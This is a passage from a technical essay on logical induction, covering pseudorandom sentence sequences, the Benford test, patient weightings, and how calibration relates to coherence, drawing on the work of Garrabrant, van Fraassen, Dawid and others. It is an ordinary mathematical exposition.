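The examples from π rest on an assumption, so they don't prove that any sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom relative to a given market. The following sketch shows that such sequences exist for every computable market and every rational p strictly between 0 and 1. It uses Wald's idea of building the sequence term by term, but with Ville's gamblers instead of combinations of rules, because weights can be fractions.

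An algorithm can list all efficient programs that write weightings, and it can compute the value of each weight because the market's prices are computable. (If a formula gives a value outside the range from 0 to 1, we replace it by 0 or 1.) For each weighting w and each ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., imagine two gamblers who bet at odds that are fair if each sentence has probability p. One bets that sentences are true and multiplies its capital on day n by

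$$1 + \varepsilon\, w_n\, (x_n - p),$$

where $x_n$ is 1 if the nth sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The other bets in the opposite direction. Put all these gamblers into one list, and let gambler j join on day j with a capital of $2^{-j}$ dollars.

On each day, we compute the gamblers' total capital for both possible values of $x_n$ and choose a value that does not increase it. Such a value always exists because the average of the two totals, with weights p and 1 − p, equals the current total. For example, if p = 1/2 and the current total is 0.94, the two totals might be 0.93 and 0.95, and we would choose the value that gives 0.93.

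The total then never exceeds the sum of the starting amounts, which is at most 1 dollar, so gambler j can never multiply its capital by more than $2^j$. But if the frequency of truth under its weighting exceeded p by more than 2ε when the total weight was W, its capital would have grown by a factor of more than $e^{\varepsilon^2 W}$, because $\log(1+v) \ge v - v^2$. This is impossible once W exceeds $j \ln 2/\varepsilon^2$. For gambler 20 with ε = 1/128, the limit is about 227,000, apart from a small correction for the days before it joined. The gambler who bets in the opposite direction gives a similar bound from below. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the frequency converges to p under every divergent weighting on the list.

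To turn the values into sentences, let X be the program that carries out this construction, and let $\phi_n$ be the claim that X outputs 1 on input n. This sentence is easy to write, and we can decide it by running X. The construction isn't circular even though the market may price these sentences, because the market is a fixed program that we can run before choosing $x_n$.

X has to compute the market's prices for day n before it can choose $x_n$, so the market cannot run X in time to set those prices. A slower market could run X and price every sentence correctly. No sequence of decidable sentences could be unpredictable to every market, and the sketch does not show that one is.

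### The Benford test

An earlier attempt to define unpredictable mathematical sentences, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), did not involve a market. It considered the first digits of extremely large powers of 3. Benford's law gives the frequency of the first digit d in many collections of numbers as $\log_{10}(1 + 1/d)$. The powers of 3 provably obey it, so about 30.1% of them begin with a 1.

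The Benford test uses the numbers $3 \uparrow^n 3$, written in a notation for repeated exponentiation. For n = 1 the number is $3^3 = 27$, and for n = 2 it is $3^{27}$, or 7,625,597,484,987. For n = 3 it is a tower of exponents with that many 3s, and probably nobody will ever learn its first digit. Someone who has to give a quick probability that this digit is a 1 can hardly do better than treat the number as a typical power of 3. An algorithm passes the test if its probabilities for the claims "the first digit of $3 \uparrow^n 3$ is a 1" converge to $\log_{10}(2)$, about 0.30103, and it computes them within a certain time limit.

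A program could pass by having the number 0.30103 written into it. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore defined a general class of sequences, which they called *irreducible patterns*, and required the algorithm to find the right probability for all of them. Let S be a set of decidable sentences that a program can recognize within the time limit. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if there is a constant c such that, for every program W and every m ≥ 3,

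$$|r(m,W) - p| < \frac{c\,K(W)\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Here r(m,W) is the frequency of truth among the first m sentences of S that W selects within the time limit, if it selects that many, and K(W) is the length of W in bits. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, after a million selected sentences the frequency can differ from p by at most 0.016 for a 10-bit program and by up to 0.16 for a 100-bit program. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are many more of them, and some will fit the early truth values by luck.

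The bound comes from the law of the iterated logarithm. If independent coin tosses decided whether each sentence was true, then with probability 1 the sentences would form an irreducible pattern. The definition thus requires the frequencies to converge at a certain speed, while pseudorandomness requires only that they converge. The definition also sets a time limit for the selecting programs, which cannot use a market's prices.

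Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their algorithm gives probabilities that converge to p on every irreducible pattern. The algorithm searches for a simple class that contains the sentence and has no simple subclass with a clearly different frequency, then uses the frequency of that class. It is only conjectured to pass the original Benford test, because nobody has shown that the first digits of $3 \uparrow^n 3$ form an irreducible pattern, or even that they follow Benford's law. Logical inductors satisfy the laws of probability in the long run, but this algorithm is not designed to.

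### Patient weightings

Neither irreducible patterns nor pseudorandom sequences include clusters, because both definitions require the frequency of truth to converge on the whole sequence. *Logical Induction* corrects this by using fewer weightings. Let f be a deferral function, which gives a later day f(n) for each day n. A divergent weighting is *f-patient* if there is a constant C such that, for every n,

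$$\sum_{i=n}^{f(n)} w_i \le C.$$

The definition limits only the weights. Unlike good feedback, it does not require the outcome for day n to be known by day f(n). If every outcome were known by then, a trader who bought $w_n$ shares of $\phi_n$ each day would never hold more than C undecided shares.

For clusters we can take f(n) = 10n. The blocks end on days 1, 11, 111, 1,111 and so on, so a block that begins on day n ends before day 10n. For example, the fourth block begins on day 112 and ends on day 1,111, which is before day 1,120. An f-patient weighting therefore gives each block a total weight of at most C, however long the block is.

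Equal weights for all days are not patient, because they give the fourth block a weight of 1,000 and the fifth a weight of 10,000. Weighting only the first day of each block is patient with C = 2. So is a weight of 1/n on day n, with C = 3, since the weights from day n to day 10n add up to about ln 10, or 2.3, when n is large. If the digits are again alternately even and odd, the frequency of truth develops as follows:

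| Blocks so far | Equal weights | Weight 1/n on day n | First day of each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The swings never shrink with equal weights, but they shrink to zero under both patient weightings. This doesn't depend on the alternation. If the parities of the digits behave like coin tosses instead, the frequency under the weighting in the last column has a standard deviation of 0.05 after 100 blocks and 0.005 after 10,000.

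Much longer blocks need a different f. If the kth block has $10^{10^k}$ sentences, it ends at roughly the tenth power of the day on which it began, so f(n) has to be at least about $n^{10}$. The sum of the weights 1/n from n to $n^{10}$ is about 9 ln n, which is unbounded, so these weights are no longer patient, but putting weight on only one sentence in each block still works.

### Varied pseudorandom sequences

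Garrabrant and colleagues also allow the probability to change from sentence to sentence. Let $p_1, p_2, \dots$ be a market-generable sequence of rational probabilities, and let S be a set of f-patient weightings. A sequence of decidable sentences that an efficient algorithm can write down is *varied pseudorandom* with these probabilities, relative to S, if for every weighting w in S

$$\frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i \cdot (p_i - \mathrm{Thm}_\Gamma(\phi_i))}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i} \approx_n 0.$$

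For example, let the odd-numbered sentences state that an Ackermann digit is a 7, and the even-numbered ones that an Ackermann digit is even. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, about 10% of the odd-numbered sentences and 50% of the even-numbered ones should be true. The sequence is then varied pseudorandom with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5, ..., but not pseudorandom with a single frequency.

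There are also one-sided versions, which require only that the average truth value does not fall below the average of the $p_i$ in the limit, or only that it does not rise above it. These can handle irrational frequencies such as $\log_{10}(2)$ by using rational numbers just below and just above the frequency.

Clusters qualify with $p_i = 1/2$ for every i and S the set of all market-generable f-patient weightings, where f(n) = 10n. Every sentence in a block has the same truth value, so the weighted frequency of truth is an average over blocks, with each block counted by its total weight. Each block's total weight is at most C, but the weights of all blocks sum to infinity. The latest block's influence on the average therefore shrinks to zero, and the frequency can stay away from 1/2 only if the weights favor blocks with even digits or blocks with odd ones. Favoring either kind would require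 information about a block's digit before the block ends. The argument assumes that neither the market's prices nor any efficient algorithm can provide this information, which is again plausible for Ackermann digits but unproved.

The sequence in which every second sentence is true still fails to be pseudorandom. For any $f$, a weighting can select an even-numbered day $n$, wait until day $f(n)$ has passed, select another even-numbered day, and so on. This weighting is patient and market-generable, and it selects only true sentences. However, the sequence is trivially varied pseudorandom with probabilities 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., because each $p_i$ equals the truth value of the corresponding sentence.

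## How calibration relates to logical coherence

If a market charges 10 cents for the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7 and 95 cents for the claim that it is not, we can tell that the prices are wrong without knowing the digit. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so the prices should add up to a dollar. These prices are incoherent, which we can see by comparing them with each other, whereas checking calibration requires comparing prices with truth values. A reasoner can have either property without the other, but a logical inductor has a form of both.

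### Coherence in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues use a definition of coherence that the logician Haim Gaifman gave in 1964. An assignment of probabilities P to sentences is coherent, relative to a theory Γ, if it meets three conditions for all sentences φ and ψ:

- If Γ proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If Γ refutes φ, then P(φ) = 0.
- If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

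The other familiar laws of probability follow. For example, if φ provably implies ψ, then P(φ) ≤ P(ψ), because φ and "not ψ" exclude each other and their probabilities therefore add up to at most 1. Gaifman showed that every coherent assignment corresponds to a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with Γ, where P(φ) is the total probability of the worlds in which φ is true.

A logical inductor's price for each sentence φ converges over time to a limit $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)$ (the Convergence theorem), and these limits are coherent (the Limit Coherence theorem).

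Both theorems rest on simple trades. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy at the low price and sell at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time with less than 40 cents at stake. Now suppose that φ and ψ exclude each other, that their prices settle at 20 and 30 cents, and that the price of "φ or ψ" settles at 60 cents. Once the deductive process has proved the exclusion, a trader sells a share of "φ or ψ" for 60 cents and buys a share each of φ and ψ for 50 cents. The shares cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 10 cents and can repeat the trade every day. (The full proofs replace the sharp price thresholds with continuous ones.)

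For a decidable sentence, the limiting price is the truth value, so Limit Coherence does not constrain its diagonal price, which the market sets much earlier. For an undecidable sentence, the limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. But undecidable sentences have no truth value in Γ to compare with a price, and the calibration theorems do not cover them.

### Neither property implies the other

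A procedure can be coherent in the limit without being well calibrated. For example, any procedure whose probabilities are coherent in the limit, such as one that Abram Demski described in 2012, can be changed to assign probability 0 to every claim that some digit of π is a 7 until a calculation settles it. Each of these probabilities still converges to the truth value, so the limits are as coherent as before. But if a tenth of the Ackermann digits are 7s, about 10% of the diagonal claims with probability 0 are true. The procedure would still be coherent in the limit if it used 90% instead of 0.

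A reasoner whose probabilities were coherent every day would be perfectly calibrated on decidable sentences, because it would always give them their truth values. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that no computable procedure can achieve this for a theory like Peano arithmetic. Such a procedure would have to give probability 1 to every theorem from the start.

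For the other direction, let $\phi_n$ be true on odd days and false on even days. Suppose a market charges 50 cents for $\phi_n$ every day but sets the price of its negation to the negation's exact truth value.

| Day | $\phi_n$ | Price of $\phi_n$ | Not $\phi_n$ | Price of not $\phi_n$ | Sum of prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 0.50 | false | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | false | 0.50 | true | 1 | 1.50 |
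| 3 | true | 0.50 | false | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | false | 0.50 | true | 1 | 1.50 |

Half of the sentences $\phi_n$ are true, which matches their price of $1/2$. The negations with price 0 are all false, and those with price 1 are all true. The prices of the sentences and the prices of their negations are therefore each calibrated, but the prices of $\phi_n$ and its negation never sum to 1.

In *Calibration* (1983), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives an example where the fault is easier to find. On each of 100 days, a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, a 50% chance of rain or snow, and a 30% chance of rain, snow or hail. The actual frequencies are 0%, 50% and 60%. Of the 200 forecasts of 30%, 60 come true, so they are perfectly calibrated as a group, even though the forecaster rates "rain or snow" as more likely than "rain, snow or hail". Van Fraassen therefore checks each kind of question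 separately, which reveals the fault in this forecaster but not in the market in the table.

### Bets on combinations of sentences

A trader can exploit that market by trading both sentences at once. On odd days it buys one share of each for 50 cents in total, and on even days it sells one share of each for $1.50 in total. Exactly one share in each pair pays a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day without knowing which share will pay.

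To cover such trades, Garrabrant and colleagues extend their theorems from single sentences to linear combinations

$$A_n = c + \alpha_1\phi_1 + \dots + \alpha_k\phi_k.$$

We get the price $\mathbb{P}_n(A_n)$ by replacing each sentence in $A_n$ with its price on day $n$, and the value $\mathbb{W}(A_n)$ in a world $\mathbb{W}$ by replacing each sentence with 1 if it is true in $\mathbb{W}$ and 0 if it is false. The coefficients must be market-generable, and the sum of their absolute values must stay below a fixed bound.

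*Affine Provability Induction* is the simplest of the extended theorems. If $\mathbb{W}(A_n) = b$ for every n and every world $\mathbb{W}$ consistent with Γ, then $\mathbb{P}_n(A_n) \approx_n b$. If the value is at least b in every such world, the price is at least b in the limit, and the same holds for upper bounds. In the example, $\phi_n$ plus its negation is worth exactly 1 in every consistent world, so the sum of the two prices converges to 1.

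Let $\phi_n^0, \dots, \phi_n^9$ be the claims that the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is 0, 1, and so on up to 9. Exactly one of them is true, so their ten prices must add up to a dollar in the limit. If each cost 12 cents, a trader could sell one share of each for 1.20 dollars and owe one dollar later. The price of "the digit is a 7" also can't stay above the price of "the digit is odd" by any fixed amount.

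The theorem applies only to implications that an efficient algorithm can list. Wherever the digit is a 7, "1+1=2" implies $\phi_n^7$, but presumably no efficient algorithm can list those places. If so, the theorem does not require $\phi_n^7$ to cost a dollar there, which would bring back the problem with which the theory began. The relation among the ten sentences holds at every place, so an algorithm can write it down without calculating any digits.

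*Affine Coherence* links the prices on the diagonal to the limiting prices and to the consistent worlds. Let $d_n$ be the diagonal price of $A_n$ and $q_n$ its limiting price, and let $u_n$ and $v_n$ be the lowest and highest values that $A_n$ has in any consistent world. Write L for the lowest limit point of a sequence and H for the highest. Then

$$L(u) \le L(q) \le L(d) \le H(d) \le H(q) \le H(v).$$

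In the long run, the diagonal prices therefore stay within the range of the limiting prices, which in turn stay within the range of the values in consistent worlds. Suppose some undecidable sentences have limiting prices between 30 and 40 cents. Their values in consistent worlds can range from 0 to 1, but their diagonal prices must also end up between 30 and 40 cents, apart from an error that shrinks to zero.

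For the sum of the ten digit sentences, each of these bounds is 1. A related theorem, Persistence of Affine Knowledge, ensures that the sum also stays close to 1 on all later days. If the market learns that the digit is odd, the prices of the five even digits fall towards zero and the prices of the five odd digits rise, which keeps the sum close to 1.

For $\phi_n^7$ alone, the bounds are 0 and 1, assuming that infinitely many of the digits are 7s and infinitely many are not. Coherence therefore does not imply that the right price is 10 cents. A market could charge 19 cents for "the digit is a 7" and 9 cents for each of the other nine claims. These prices add up to a dollar and satisfy every logical relation among the ten sentences. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, this market overprices 7s by 9 cents, and we need Recurring Unbiasedness to rule that out.

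*Affine Recurring Unbiasedness* combines the calibration and coherence guarantees. Suppose each affine combination of sentences $A_n$ has the same value in every consistent world, and let the bias be the weighted average of price minus value. Then 0 is a limit point of the bias under every market-generable divergent weighting. Recurring Unbiasedness is the special case where each combination is a single sentence.

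We can't get the general theorem by adding up the biases of single sentences, because those biases might be close to zero on different days. Suppose a market charges 60 cents for each sentence of clusters, which states that a digit is even, and 60 cents for the claim that the same digit is odd. With alternating blocks, the frequencies of "even" and "odd" each move back and forth between about 9% and 91%. Both pass through 60% infinitely often, so with equal weights each bias keeps returning to zero. But the pair always costs $1.20 and is worth $1, so the bias of the combination is 0.20 every day.

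The theorem also applies to estimates of quantities. The combination $\phi_n^1 + 2\phi_n^2 + \dots + 9\phi_n^9$ equals the digit, and its price is the market's estimate of the digit. If every digit has a price of 10 cents, the estimate is 4.5. If a 7 has a price of 19 cents and every other digit has a price of 9 cents, the estimate is 4.75. If the average digit is 4.5, this second estimate is too high by 0.25 on average, so a logical inductor could not keep making it.

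For decidable sentences, unbiasedness on combinations is enough to derive approximate coherence. Let $A_n$ be the sum of the ten digit sentences, and use the weights

$$w_n = \mathrm{Ind}_{0.01}(\mathbb{P}_n(A_n) > 1.1).$$

A day gets positive weight only if the ten prices add up to more than 1.10 dollars. The true value is always 1 dollar, so the bias under this weighting is always above 0.1. As with the self-referential sentences earlier, the weights must then have a finite sum, so the ten prices can add up to more than 1.11 dollars on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any other margin, and for sums that are too low.

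### Inductive coherence

*Inductive Coherence* had proposed a weaker standard a few months before *Logical Induction*. It applies to sequences of sentences that an algorithm can write down efficiently, and it has three conditions:

- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each $\phi_n$ provably implies $\phi_{n+1}$, then the diagonal probabilities $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ converge.
- If exactly one of $\phi_n$, $\psi_n$ and $\theta_n$ is provably true for every n, then the sum of their diagonal probabilities tends to 1.

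The third condition concerns groups of three sentences, but it extends to larger groups. Suppose exactly one of a, b, c and d is true. In the limit, the probabilities of a, b and "c or d" add up to 1, and so do those of c, d and "neither c nor d". Together these six probabilities add up to 2. The probabilities of "c or d" and "neither c nor d" add up to 1, so subtracting them leaves 1 as the sum for a, b, c and d. Repeating this step shows that the probabilities of the ten digit sentences also add up to 1 in the limit.

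Inductive coherence also applies to infinitely many sentences that exclude each other. Let $\phi_n$ be the claim that the first run of a thousand 7s in π starts at the nth place, and let $\psi_n$ be the claim that it starts at or before the nth place. Each $\psi_n$ implies the next, so their diagonal probabilities converge to some number p. Exactly one of $\psi_{n-1}$, $\phi_n$ and "not $\psi_n$" is true, so their probabilities sum to 1 in the limit. The probabilities of $\psi_{n-1}$ and "not $\psi_n$" tend to p and 1 − p, so the probability of $\phi_n$ must tend to 0.

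*Inductive Coherence* includes an algorithm that meets the standard. The algorithm runs randomly chosen programs and reads their outputs as lists of claims. It accepts a list if a limited search finds no contradiction with the axioms and the lists accepted so far. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the accepted claims include it.

This procedure doesn't count how often similar sentences have been true. The paper acknowledges that there is no reason to expect such an algorithm to assign 10% probability to a claim that an unpredictable digit has a particular value. A reasoner who assigned 19% to the digit being 7 and 9% to each of the other digits would pass all the tests for these sentences.

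Every logical inductor is inductively coherent. In the second condition, for example, each sentence implies the next, so the limiting prices $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi_n)$ cannot fall as n grows. They therefore converge, and by Affine Coherence the diagonal prices converge to the same number.

### What a Dutch book argument demands

By the classical Dutch book theorem, a bookie can find a set of bets that loses the reasoner money in every consistent world exactly when the reasoner's prices are incoherent. All consistent worlds agree on the truth value of a decidable sentence, so a reasoner who buys one share of a false decidable sentence at 10 cents loses money in all of them. Only a logically omniscient reasoner could therefore meet the classical standard of coherence.

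The logical induction criterion uses plausible worlds instead of consistent ones, so it allows a price of 10 cents until a proof is found. But a trader can still make unlimited profits from ten prices that keep adding up to $1.20. The criterion therefore keeps the part of the classical argument about relations among sentences, as long as a trader can find those relations efficiently.

### Can calibration justify coherence?

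Van Fraassen wanted to justify the laws of probability by frequencies instead of bets. He distinguishes whether an opinion is reasonable, which we should be able to tell at once, from whether it is vindicated, which depends on later events. An opinion is unreasonable, he argues, if nothing that happens could vindicate it. Vindication means not losing money on the betting view, and calibration for someone who thinks of probabilities as frequencies.

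Van Fraassen therefore requires forecasts to be *potentially calibrated*. A finite set of forecasts is potentially calibrated if we can add more cases, to which the forecaster would give the same probabilities on every question, and describe a course of events in which the forecasts match the frequencies as closely as we like. He proves that forecasts are potentially calibrated if and only if they obey the laws of probability.

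In one of his examples, a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain all day and a 30% chance of a dry day. The chance that one or the other happens should be 50%. Those forecasts would be perfectly calibrated over ten days with two days of constant rain, three dry days and five mixed days. But suppose that the forecaster says 60%. In any collection of days, the frequency of "one or the other" is the sum of the two separate frequencies. The errors of the three forecasts must therefore add up to at least 10 percentage points, so at least one forecast is off by more than 3 points, however many days we add. (Van Fraassen puts the minimum error at the full size of the violation, here 10 points, but his inequality gives that only for the sum of the errors. The smaller bound is enough for his theorem.)

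The market whose prices for a pair total 0.50 or 1.50 is not a counterexample, even though both of its series are calibrated, because van Fraassen groups cases together only if all their forecasts agree. The market's prices for $\phi_n$ and its negation are 0.5 and 0 on odd days and 0.5 and 1 on even days, so odd and even days belong to different groups. No possible frequencies among the odd days could match both prices.

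He describes a more natural case of the same mistake. A forecaster in Toronto looks up the frequency of rain or snow in an almanac and gives a 1 in 5 chance of precipitation, then sees a cold, overcast December sky and gives a 1 in 3 chance of snow. Both may be correct frequencies, one for all days and the other for days like this one, but snow can't be more likely than precipitation. On days when the forecaster gives snow a 1 in 3 chance, the almanac's figure is too low. Market-generable weightings can select sentences in a similar way, using the prices of other sentences, which is why unbiasedness on all of these weightings is so much stronger than calibration within each series.

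The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony gave a related argument from frequencies in 1988. In a 1985 paper, Teddy Seidenfeld was skeptical of calibration as a standard for forecasters. He pointed out that, by a theorem of the statistician Philip Dawid, coherent forecasters who receive feedback are almost certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. Two of them may disagree about everything that matters and still both expect to be calibrated. In the short run, a calibration score encourages forecasters to hedge, for example by stating a base rate when they could give a better forecast.

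These objections count against using calibration to choose the best forecaster, but van Fraassen's argument uses it only to exclude forecasters who could not possibly be calibrated. He holds that rationality sets limits and leaves the choice within them open. Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, defends calibration on finite sets of predictions, arguing that it allows people to anticipate the distribution of utilities that a policy will produce.

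A harder question for van Fraassen is why a forecaster should care about possible calibration instead of closeness to the truth. In the odd-and-even example, the incoherent market has a total squared error of 0.25 on each pair of sentences. A coherent market that charged 50 cents for each sentence would have a total squared error of 0.5, so coherence alone would not make the prices more accurate.

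Accuracy arguments answer this by comparing each incoherent forecaster with a suitable coherent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes their general form, in which an opinion is faulty if some alternative would have done better however the world turned out. On odd days, replacing the market's prices of 0.5 and 0 with 0.75 and 0.25 would reduce the total squared error from 0.25 to 0.125 if $\phi_n$ is true, and from 1.25 to 1.125 if it is false. We can therefore tell that the new prices are better without knowing which sentence is true.

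What such an argument requires of a reasoner depends on which worlds we count as possible. If we allow only consistent worlds, the most accurate price for any decidable sentence is its truth value, so the reasoner has to be omniscient again. Van Fraassen's version can avoid this if we treat "has the digit 7" as an attribute that any place in the decimal expansion of π might have. The probabilities of the ten possible digits at a place must then add up to 1, but the reasoner doesn't have to know which digit is there.

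### Coherence over time

Seidenfeld's point about forecasters who expect to be calibrated is closely related to the *reflection principle*, which van Fraassen proposed in 1984:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{now}}(\phi \mid \Pr\nolimits_{\text{later}}(\phi) = r) = r.$$

A person who follows the reflection principle and learns that their probability for φ will be 80% tomorrow adopts 80% today. In effect, the person expects tomorrow's probabilities to be calibrated.

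Ordinary probability theory gives a similar result for reasoners who learn by observation. Suppose there is a 25% chance that tomorrow's evidence will raise a probability to 90%, and a 75% chance that it will lower it to 10%. Today's probability must already be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30%. A logical inductor changes its prices in response to proofs and calculations instead of observations, but it satisfies a similar rule in the limit.

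To state the rule, Garrabrant and colleagues define the market's expected value of a quantity X between 0 and 1 as

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{P}_n(\text{“}X > i/n\text{”}).$$

The quantity can be one of the market's own future prices, as long as the theory can describe computations. That price is a definite number, but the market may not be able to work it out yet. For any deferral function f and any efficiently computable sequence of sentences,

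$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \approx_n \mathbb{E}_n(\text{“}\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\text{”}).$$

For the claim that an Ackermann digit is a 7, let f(n) be a day by which the market price reflects the actual digit. The price on that day will be close to $1 if the digit is a 7 and close to $0 if it isn't. If the market assigns these outcomes probabilities of 10% and 90%, the expected price on day f(n) is about 10 cents, and so is today's price.

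The *Self-Trust* theorem is closer to the reflection principle. Let $p_n$ be a market-generable sequence of rational probabilities, and let $I_n = \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p_n)$, where the widths $\delta_n$ are positive and efficiently computable. This indicator is 1 if the later price is clearly above $p_n$ and 0 if it is not above $p_n$ at all. Write $\mathbb{1}(\phi_n)$ for the quantity that is 1 if $\phi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

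$$\mathbb{E}_n(\text{“}\mathbb{1}(\phi_n) \cdot I_n\text{”}) \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n \cdot \mathbb{E}_n(\text{“}I_n\text{”}),$$

where $\gtrsim_n$ means that any shortfall of the left side tends to 0. For example, suppose the market gives a 25% chance that the price of a sentence will be clearly above 80 cents on day f(n), and no chance that it will be only slightly above. Then it must give a probability of at least about 20% to the sentence being true and having such a price. Given that later price, the sentence has a probability of at least 80%.

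Self-trust relates a logical inductor's present prices to its expected future prices, so it does not by itself show that the future prices will be accurate. Dawid's coherent forecaster is also confident that it will be calibrated, and it may be wrong. The separate theorems on unbiasedness compare a logical inductor's prices with actual truth values.

The exact reflection principle fails for some self-referential sentences. Let $\chi_n$ be true exactly when its own price on day f(n) is below 50 cents. If that price is 50 cents, $\chi_n is false$, so anyone who understands the sentence should give it probability 0 conditional on that price, whereas the reflection principle would require 50%.

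The Self-Trust theorem avoids the conflict because its indicator is continuous. With $p_n = 0.5$, the indicator is positive only when the later price is above 50 cents, and $\chi_n$ is then false. The left side therefore tends to 0, so by the theorem the expected value of the indicator must also tend to 0. This means the market comes to give very little probability to its later price being clearly above 50 cents. With $p_n = 0.49$ and a narrow indicator, a later price near 50 cents gets full weight, and the market gives $\chi_n$ a probability of about 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a logical inductor gives $\chi_n$ a very low probability if its later price is exactly 50 cents, but roughly 50% if that price is only known to be extremely close to 50 cents.

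## Other forecasters with calibration guarantees

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves that coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated. It considers someone who forecasts rain one day ahead and learns each day's weather before making the next forecast. The forecaster has a single probability distribution Π over everything that might happen. Each forecast is the probability under Π of rain the next day, conditional on everything that has happened so far.

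To check the forecasts, an examiner picks out test days. The examiner may use any rule, however hard to compute, but has to decide about each day before seeing its weather. After k days, let $\nu_k$ be the number of test days so far, $f_k$ the share of them with rain, and $q_k$ the average forecast on them. The theorem is that, with probability 1 according to Π,

$$\text{if } \nu_k \to \infty, \text{ then } f_k - q_k \to 0.$$

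To prove this, we divide the error on the jth test day (1 for rain or 0 for dry weather, minus the forecast) by j. Under Π, each term has an expected value of 0 given the past. The variances are at most 1/4, 1/16, 1/36 and so on, which add up to about 0.41. A sum of such terms converges with probability 1, and by a standard lemma the average error then tends to 0.

Unlike Recurring Unbiasedness, this result puts no limit on the examiner's computing time, and the error converges. But the probability of 1 comes from Π, which may be badly wrong about the weather. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane mentions a person who is certain of rain on every odd-numbered day and of dry weather on every even-numbered day. This person is coherent and fully expects to be calibrated, but a single wet week would prove them wrong.

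Coherence also prevents such a forecaster from learning from a bad record. Suppose that each day someone states a temperature that the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. Under Π, whether each maximum exceeds the stated temperature is like an independent toss of a fair coin. If 800 of the first 1,000 maxima turn out higher than stated, Π gave that a probability of less than $10^{-80}$. Π already fixes how the forecaster responds to every possible record, so making an extra correction by stating higher temperatures would be incoherent, even though it would seem sensible. Dawid found it hard to accept a theory that gives probability 0 to something that regularly happens to real forecasters. Kadane replied that no finite record contradicts a claim about a limit.

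Whether a Bayesian is in fact calibrated depends on the prior. One simple prior treats days as independent, with an unknown chance of rain. After r rainy days out of n, it gives the forecast (r+1)/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule. If the frequency of rain converges, these forecasts converge to the same number and are calibrated. But if each day's weather repeats the previous day's 80% of the time, the forecasts approach 50%, while it rains on 80% of the days that follow a wet one. A calibration test on only those days will find an error of 30 percentage points.

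### A sequence that contradicts every forecast

Dawid asked whether any distribution could be calibrated on all sequences, and thought it doubtful. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. He lets the chance of rain depend on the forecast. It rains with probability x + 1/2 after a forecast x of at most 50%, and with probability 1 − x after a higher one. So no forecast matches the frequency of rain on the days it is given. For example, it rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%.

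This argument needs a forecast that recurs exactly. In a comment on it, Dawid described a simpler opponent, who makes it rain if and only if the forecast is below 50%. Against Laplace's rule, the result is as follows:

| Day | Rainy days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 0.500 | dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 0.333 | rain |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.500 | dry |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.400 | rain |
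| 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.500 | dry |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.429 | rain |
| 1,000 | 499 of 999 | 0.4995 | rain |

Suppose it rains every second day and the forecasts approach 50%, which matches the overall frequency of rain, but it never rains when the forecast is exactly 50% and always rains when the forecast is slightly lower.

The usual measure of miscalibration, the $\ell_1$ calibration error, adds up the errors for each exact forecast separately:

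$$\mathrm{calerr}(T) = \sum_{p} \big|\, m_T(p) - p \cdot n_T(p) \,\big|,$$

where $n_T(p)$ is the number of days up to T with forecast p, and $m_T(p)$ is the number of those days with rain. Against this opponent, all days with the same forecast have the same weather, so no errors cancel. Each day contributes at least 1/2, and the total is at least T/2 for any deterministic forecaster. If an algorithm computes the forecasts, another algorithm can compute the contrary weather, so no computable forecaster is calibrated even on all computable sequences. The self-referential sentences $\chi_n$ do the same thing to a market.

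A forecaster can still do well on a particular sequence. Dawid (1985) shows in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that any two series of forecasts that meet a strong criterion of calibration on the same sequence must agree in the limit. To see why, suppose that the days used to test calibration may depend on both forecasters, and that one forecast exceeds the other by at least 5 percentage points on infinitely many days. If we test calibration on exactly those days, the two average forecasts differ by at least 5 points, so the frequency of rain cannot match both.

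Two logical inductors' prices can differ forever because neither inductor has to pass tests that use the other's prices. In an earlier example, one market's prices for statements about certain binary digits of π approach the statements' truth values, while another's stay near 50 cents.

### Randomized forecasts

To make a forecaster miscalibrated, the opponent has to know the forecast before choosing the weather. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can stay calibrated by drawing each forecast at random, even if the opponent knows the method and all past draws but not today's draw.

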